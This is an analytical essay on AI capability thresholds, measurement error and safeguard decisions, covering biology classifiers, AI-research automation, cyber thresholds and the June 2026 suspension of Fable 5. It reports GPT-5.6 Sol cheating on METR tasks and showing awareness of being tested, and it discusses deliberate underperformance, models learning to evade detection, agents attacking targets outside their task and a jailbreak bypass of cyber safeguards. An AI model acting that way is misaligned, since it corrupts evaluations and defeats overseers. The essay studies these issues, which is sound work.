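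The main advantage of committing to levels in advance is that it leaves less room to reinterpret a result once a product launch depends on it. Levels based on time saved on a task would also suit the evidence better, because a trial can measure time saved, unlike the ability to replace a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic's experience counts somewhat against the idea. It dropped a requirement for prespecified tests in October 2024 because, in its view, they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. The 5× cut-off that no model could reach is an example of the problem. A warning level is still a cut score on a proxy, with the usual errors, and several levels would produce more false alarms than one.

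These objections apply mostly to levels that a developer sets once and never revises. The developer could revise them on a published schedule and apply each revision only to models it hasn't yet tested, so that it doesn't change the tests in response to an awkward result. Choosing the bottlenecks would still be difficult, since removing one matters little if attackers can't get past the next.

### Refusing legitimate biologists

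There are two kinds of false positive. A developer may put safeguards on a model that couldn't have helped an attacker, or a classifier may block a harmless request to a model that could have helped one. Anthropic has published figures only for the second kind, and only for Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier that blocks these requests. The delay would also have kept the model from people who had no biology questions. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so people who asked about their symptoms or laboratory results could still get an answer, though perhaps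 a worse one.

At launch, then, the classifier detected whether content was about biology more than whether it was dangerous. Like Alberta's eugenics board, it did little to distinguish between cases within its field.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model had dropped by about 85% in its own tests, a large improvement for students, patients and doctors. But we can't work out from a percentage reduction how many harmless requests the classifier still blocks, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many dangerous ones it now misses. The company said only that it had verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Without both error rates, outsiders cannot judge whether the classifier has become more accurate or mostly more lenient.

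Attackers are so rare that even an excellent classifier would mainly block innocent people, just as a polygraph mainly fails loyal employees. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, and the classifier catches 99% of those requests while blocking 1% of the harmless ones. About one blocked request in 1,000 would then come from an attacker. Blocking the other 999 may be justified if the attacker could cause an epidemic and the other users only get slightly worse answers, but it is harder to justify if some of those users are researchers working on a vaccine.

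Most of the burden still falls on those researchers. After the August update, Fable 5 continued to pass requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate research can involve the same steps as dangerous work. For example, researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. If the restrictions delay a useful drug by a year, patients won't know that a classifier was partly responsible.

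The safeguards also make it harder to check the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some organisations also withheld questions because Anthropic would keep a record of them for 30 days. Outsiders therefore need special access from Anthropic to check whether the restrictions it imposed are necessary.

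Anthropic's answer for biologists is to check the person instead of the request. It now has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme developed with the US government. This should help researchers at universities and drug companies, whose identity and purpose are fairly easy to confirm. It will probably do less for independent researchers or small laboratories in countries that Anthropic's staff know little about, because they have less paperwork to prove their work is legitimate, even though it may be just as legitimate.

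## Thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research

Developers have also set thresholds for models that can do AI research. Crossing one of these would mostly restrict the developer itself, whereas biology safeguards mostly restrict its customers. The fear is that a model will speed up AI research and help to build a better model, which will speed it up again, until abilities grow faster than anyone can test them or design safeguards. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme versions of this may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't good enough to measure how much of AI research has been automated.

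### Three developers' definitions

Anthropic's threshold, in the policy that took effect in July 2026, is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automated research plausibly explains the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

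OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI progressing five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level if it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

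The consequences vary widely. In February 2026 Anthropic said that if it became less confident that its model fell short of the threshold, it would have to make its public Risk Reports more comprehensive. Google DeepMind calls for tighter security and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's framework is the most drastic, requiring the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has also said it would slow or stop whenever it found that proceeding posed an unacceptable safety risk, but this commitment leaves the decision to its discretion.

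A company whose research ran three times as fast as before would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed criterion for Critical. Each developer judges whether it has crossed its own threshold. The developer loses time and money from a false positive, while a false negative mostly harms other people.

### From task scores to a staff survey

Anthropic's earlier test was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had used task scores to argue that its models could not, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the tasks for that argument to work. One task was to make code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up.

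Public benchmarks had the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. As with the biology quizzes, only a failing score was informative. Anthropic adds that no public benchmark can show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

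For Opus 4.6, that evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the questions in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

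Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer. Anthropic sent the five direct messages and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR thought it more accurate to say that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not said. It expected Anthropic to make this clear.

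The survey's worst fault is its range of answers. People who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to tick the same box. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company needs to know whether the chance is below 10% to apply the rule for weighing errors, and the survey answers couldn't show this. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

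Following up only with the dissenters also biases the result. Suppose eight of 16 people think a model meets the threshold, but two people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Eight people still answer yes, two of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those eight, it corrects the two mistaken yeses but not the two mistaken noes, and the count falls from eight, which was correct, to six. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its dissenters hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

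The survey's wording was biased in the same direction. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs on ruling the next safety level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". The respondents' employer also wants to release the model, which could influence their answers, since forensic experts shifted their scores after a few minutes with a lawyer.

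Staff may, however, overstate what a model can do. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Partly because of that work, METR doubts that employees can judge how AI affects their own output. It doubts even more that they can estimate what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

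METR treats the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right. Even if all 16 had said no independently, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that result surprising. But asking 160 people wouldn't help much if they all had the same limited experience of the model and read the same leading question.

Questions about speed are hard to answer even for someone with no stake in the result. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out in a comment that asking how much AI accelerates "current work" ignores how AI changes which work people do. If a researcher asks Claude for ten small programs in an afternoon, and each would have taken her a day to write by hand, she has not gained ten days if she would never have written them herself.

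### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude reached AL3 or above for more than 90% of the work and AL4 for 26%, up from under 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

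Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. This makes it practical to rate a huge number of tasks, but a model's ratings of how much help another model needed may be consistently wrong, which would inflate or deflate the index. An outsider could measure any such bias by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't settle whether research had doubled in speed. Imagine a fixed list of tasks that researchers do one after another. If each kind of task takes up some share of the original time, then:

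Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (sum of each share ÷ the speed-up on that share)

If Claude did its 26% instantly and changed nothing else, the overall speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. If it also doubled the speed of the next 64%, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.32 + 0.10), or 2.4. The same index value could therefore come from a company well below the twofold threshold or one well above it.

### Has the pace doubled?

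Anthropic also measures speed more directly, by tracking how fast its models' scores rise on a combined index of benchmarks. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic did not treat the twofold criterion as met. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the criterion.

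That same week METR published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main finding, that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this was higher than the Haiku figure because METR had included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

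If the uncertainty around 1.9 follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between about 35% and 55%, depending on how one treats the lopsided range. That would have been more than enough to trigger safeguards under the precautionary approach Anthropic took to biology in 2025, but it is not enough if the company has to show that it has crossed the line. Based on the policy and METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. She works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

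The words "observe or expect" give her reading some support, since the definition can apply to a company that expects to reach double speed but hasn't yet. Two other details of the definition could change the answer in either direction.

One question is how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. If the pace of research rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.72. For AI alone to raise it to 2 with the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25. The policy, as Cotra describes it, seems to require only that AI plausibly explains the overall doubling.

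The other is the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little. If AI made research 10% faster in those months, the 1.9 would become 2.1 relative to a period without AI. But METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was 10% faster in some earlier sustained period, the 1.9 would fall to 1.7 relative to that period. The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

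Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain isn't an equal gain for the whole company. The two figures needn't conflict. If staff spend 55% of the time on their own work and the rest waiting for training runs, making their work 12 times as fast only doubles the overall pace.

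Anthropic's models may have crossed the early-warning threshold sooner than the company acknowledged. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models as of mid-July had already crossed it, though it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

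Outsiders can't properly check whether Anthropic has crossed such a threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if faster progress is the danger, but it also means that the stronger the evidence of a crossing, the less of it the public is likely to see. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

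### One model, three time horizons

A threshold decision can also depend on how testers score a single test. In June 2026 METR (2026) estimated the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

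To find the horizon, testers fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. It can take this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 11.3 hours and b equal to 1, a model would succeed on 85% of two-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks.

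GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It normally scores these attempts as failures, but it also calculated what the result would be if it didn't. The last column applies an invented rule that would restrict any model with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week.

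| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Under a 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Unrestricted |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Restricted |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Restricted |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates spread so widely because few tasks are long enough to measure long horizons. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 40-hour tasks, and solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers discard those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts therefore put the horizon below 40 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

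All three rules can misstate a model's research ability. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure the ability to do sound research, but it underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but cheated. Counting it as success overstates research ability, because finding a leaked answer is a different skill from working it out. That rule may still be quite a good measure of a different danger, since a model that gets round a test's restrictions may get round others. Discarding the attempts could bias the result either way, because the tasks on which a model doesn't cheat may be unlike the rest. METR also thinks that prompts and task instructions affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate depends partly on how the test is set up.

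METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had to approve the publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The argument from the trend is reasonable for most models, but it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend, which is the case a threshold is supposed to catch.

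### Models that score below their ability

*Under-elicitation* means testers fail to get a model's best performance. They may give it poor tools, too little time or instructions it handles badly. The score is then too low, and the likely error is failing to detect that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's survey tried to allow for this by asking about the next three months with modestly better tools, but this required respondents to forecast instead of measure.

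A model might also underperform deliberately, as Alabama's lawyers feared Joseph Smith had on his IQ tests. This too makes evaluators more likely to miss that the model has crossed the threshold, and averaging repeated tests won't remove the error.

The effect of a model recognising a test is harder to correct for. A model that behaves well because it suspects someone is watching will look safer than it is. On a test of ability, it might hold back or try harder, so its score could be too low or too high. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

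Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of tasks but recognises 30% of the attempts as tests and fails those on purpose. Its observed success rate is 42%, so its 50% time horizon comes out shorter than those tasks when it should be longer. Testers could recover the 60% by dropping every attempt in which the model mentioned a test, but only if it always mentioned its suspicions. Published rates of test recognition are usually minimums, because testers can count only the suspicions a model expresses.

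METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so overtly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. This view is sensible, but it makes improvement hard to prove, because a low rate of cheating could mean either that the developer has fixed the problem or that the model hides it better. Testing before release can't distinguish the two without deep access to the company's systems.

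### When weak indicators are enough

Developers reply that the decision doesn't have to depend on a single measure, and that several weak indicators together can still rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Besides the survey, Anthropic gave METR benchmark trends, an analysis of how staff used Opus 4.6 and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this additional evidence meaningful, but it also needed its own test results and the model's record in public use to agree that the risk was very low.

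The reply is sound if the indicators fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and each of four indicators is half as likely to look reassuring for a model that has crossed it as for one that hasn't. If all four look reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If they all share one flaw, such as a model that underperforms whenever it is tested, the last three add no information and the chance is still 11%. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can clear the model only when the chance is below 10%, which is true in the first case but not the second.

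How precise the evidence must be also depends on how close a system is to the threshold. In early 2026 Opus 4.6 made mistakes that ruled it out as a replacement for an entry-level researcher, so fairly crude evidence was enough. By November the estimates of Anthropic's speed-up lay on both sides of 2, and another indicator would have had to be much more precise than the existing ones to settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

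Some of the best evidence also becomes available only after a model is released, too late to inform the decision to release it. METR relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This evidence is independent of what Anthropic's staff believed, and it covers far more attempts than any test could.

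## Cyber-capability thresholds and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Testers can check much more directly whether a model can break into a computer than whether it could help someone start an epidemic, because they can give it a real browser or a simulated network and see whether its attack works. Cyber thresholds can therefore rest on better evidence than thresholds for biology or AI research. But when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model in June 2026, officials had no published threshold to apply, and the threshold they have since adopted is secret.

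### From High to Critical

OpenAI has two levels of cyber ability that call for stronger safeguards, High and Critical. A model reaches each level by meeting either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) defines Critical. A *zero-day exploit* attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | Exploiting flaws | Running attacks | First model |
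|---|---|---|---|
| High | Develops working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely | Meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

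OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High, a precaution like those taken for biology. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

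OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. Anthropic needed eleven months and several newer models to go from "cannot rule out" to "probably" on CB-1, its lower threshold for biological weapons. Astra may have exceeded its threshold by more, but the tests used on it were also much more direct.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an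 ordinary user's account.

A working exploit is the ability itself, not a proxy for it. But the definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. Its announcement also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition. So OpenAI still had to judge how far a few successes generalise, the second of Kane's four inferences. If that judgement was wrong, the mistake was on the side of caution and cost OpenAI something, which makes it easier to trust. (The cost wasn't pure loss, since calling a model uniquely capable is also good publicity.)

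OpenAI restricted Astra because of the Critical label but still decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with the most advanced cyber work open only to a small group of testers at first and later to more defenders. On OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 60% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI relies on other layers to stop such an attacker, including classifiers and a stricter policy for suspicious accounts.

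The safeguards also have to cover attacks that no user asked for. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 50 such tests, Astra's result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Astra may also have recognised the simulation as a test, since it was modelled on a well-known incident.

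Users bear most of the false positives. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops if a business is running Astra inside its own software.

### Ten runs on a simulated network

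The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. One model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

These runs are too few to show that the ability had doubled. Wilson's formula, which produced the misleading margins for the Static-99, works here because the question is about a rate over many runs. It gives a 95% range of about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the later version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. To have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, the institute would need about 42 runs of each version.

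Suppose a regulator restricted every model that finished at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach the cut-off 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time.

However, the exact success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try again. Over six independent attempts, a model with a 30% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and one with a 60% rate has a chance above 99%. Finishing the range at all then matters more than the difference between 3 and 6. On a real network, though, the defenders may notice the first failed attempt and prevent a second. A regulator would have to decide which situation its threshold covers before deciding how many runs it needs.

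### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

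On Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5.30 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

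Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out the two legal grounds: a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation for cases where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter noted the risk of military-intelligence use, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both reports can be right, because a letter can cite a legal category of risk without giving evidence that a particular model poses it.

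Specialists in export control questioned whether the department had this power. People use an AI model over the internet and never receive a copy, and the regulations do not control remote access.

Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. The rule covered engineers at Anthropic and, according to a British MP, would have cut off hospitals that were using Fable 5, but it did not apply to American criminals. Anthropic already prohibited use from inside China.

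On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. In exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity.

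### What officials and Anthropic say happened

Anthropic is an interested party because it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing and wanted its best product back on sale. The officials had an interest too, since the administration had been disputing military use of Anthropic's models with the company for months. David Sacks, a White House adviser who gave the fullest public version of the government's case, denied any connection with that dispute. Most of the other officials spoke anonymously.

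| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the release approved? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead | The government explicitly approved it |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything, and the first call gave no details |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | It was narrow and revealed only minor flaws |

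Sacks's account is in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The rest comes mainly from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

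The two accounts are partly compatible on the first two disagreements. The government could have approved the release while Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible, because Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Amodei may also have declined to withdraw the model but offered to fix it, which would fit parts of both accounts. The third disagreement is technical and matters most for judging the restriction.

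The news outlet Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having already used the bypass, though the evidence behind this suspicion was unclear. The suspicion would have been a much stronger reason to act quickly than Amazon's report alone, but Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also says that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

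If that is correct, the bypass gave attackers no uplift on the tasks in the report, and a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same result from a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the model had given only the kind of help defenders need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

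However, in its comparison, Anthropic doesn't say how much help the weaker models received. Spotting a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it in a large program, so the comparison would overstate the weaker models' abilities if Anthropic had shown them where to look.

The comparison is also limited to what Amazon's researchers obtained, while the government was worried about what else the same bypass might unlock. Whether the report is reassuring on this point depends on what the researchers tried. If they had tried 20 tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and the bypass had failed on all of them, its true success rate on such tasks would probably be below 14%. If they hadn't tried any, the report would provide no evidence about them. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a trial of such tasks.

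The officials' accounts also don't name any task that Fable 5 performed and a weaker model could not. One official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they didn't exceed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a model becomes a threat when it is very capable and someone can get past its safeguards, so it doesn't matter that Amazon's examples were trivial. The rule is coherent, but nobody had defined "Mythos level". And if every model's safeguards can be bypassed in some way, as Anthropic believes, the rule would eventually require suspending every model above the bar.

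Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so a statement published by CAISI would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's account. The assessment also doesn't contradict the order, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one serious gap.

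The suspension may have been reasonable given what officials knew. Suppose that a day without Fable 5 did a twentieth as much harm as a day with a dangerous bypass open. By the rule for weighing errors, suspending the model was then right if the chance that the bypass was dangerous exceeded about 5%. On 12 June, officials had a warning from a credible company and no time to test it, so they could easily have put the chance above 5%. A temporary suspension can also be reversed, so an even lower chance would justify it.

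The rest of the 19-day suspension is harder to defend. The cost ratio stayed the same, but the probability should have fallen once the government saw how weaker models did on the same tasks. Blocking all cybersecurity requests, as Anthropic had done with almost all biology requests at launch, might also have been enough. The best counterargument is that such a block would have depended on the same kind of safeguard that Amazon had just bypassed.

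The episode may also make future bypasses harder to learn about. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A developer that expects 90 minutes' notice after a report of a bypass has a reason not to share that report.

### A stricter classifier and a severity scale

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That rate is the classifier's sensitivity to one known technique, and it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch unreported ones.

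The drawback is that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Fable 5 had already launched with what the company calls a large "safety margin", meaning that it deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, but Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. An attacker can therefore still find them unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it, while programmers whose harmless requests are blocked get answers from a weaker model. If Anthropic is right, this part of the fix probably did more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers. This part would do more good if the same technique also worked on harder tasks, but Anthropic denies that it does.

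Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of tasks | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works within a try or two |
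| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

A scale like this would have helped in June because it separates questions that officials and Anthropic were arguing about together. Anthropic was talking mostly about capability gain, and the government mostly about breadth.

The published proposal has no rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule could reverse a decision. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, a jailbreak that gives no capability gain but scores 3 on everything else totals 9. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and breadth, and 1 on the other two criteria, totals 8, although it is plainly more dangerous. Multiplying the scores ranks the two correctly, at 0 and 9. But one mistaken zero would then reduce a dangerous jailbreak's overall score to zero, so whoever scores capability gain would have a great deal of power.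 If that is the developer, the results on forensic experts are a reason for concern.

Capability gain is measured against whatever tools exist at the time, so its baseline moves, whereas the biology thresholds use fixed dates. A moving baseline is reasonable for judging a jailbreak, because taking a model offline helps only if attackers can't currently get the same capability elsewhere. It would be a bad baseline for deciding whether models in general had become too dangerous.

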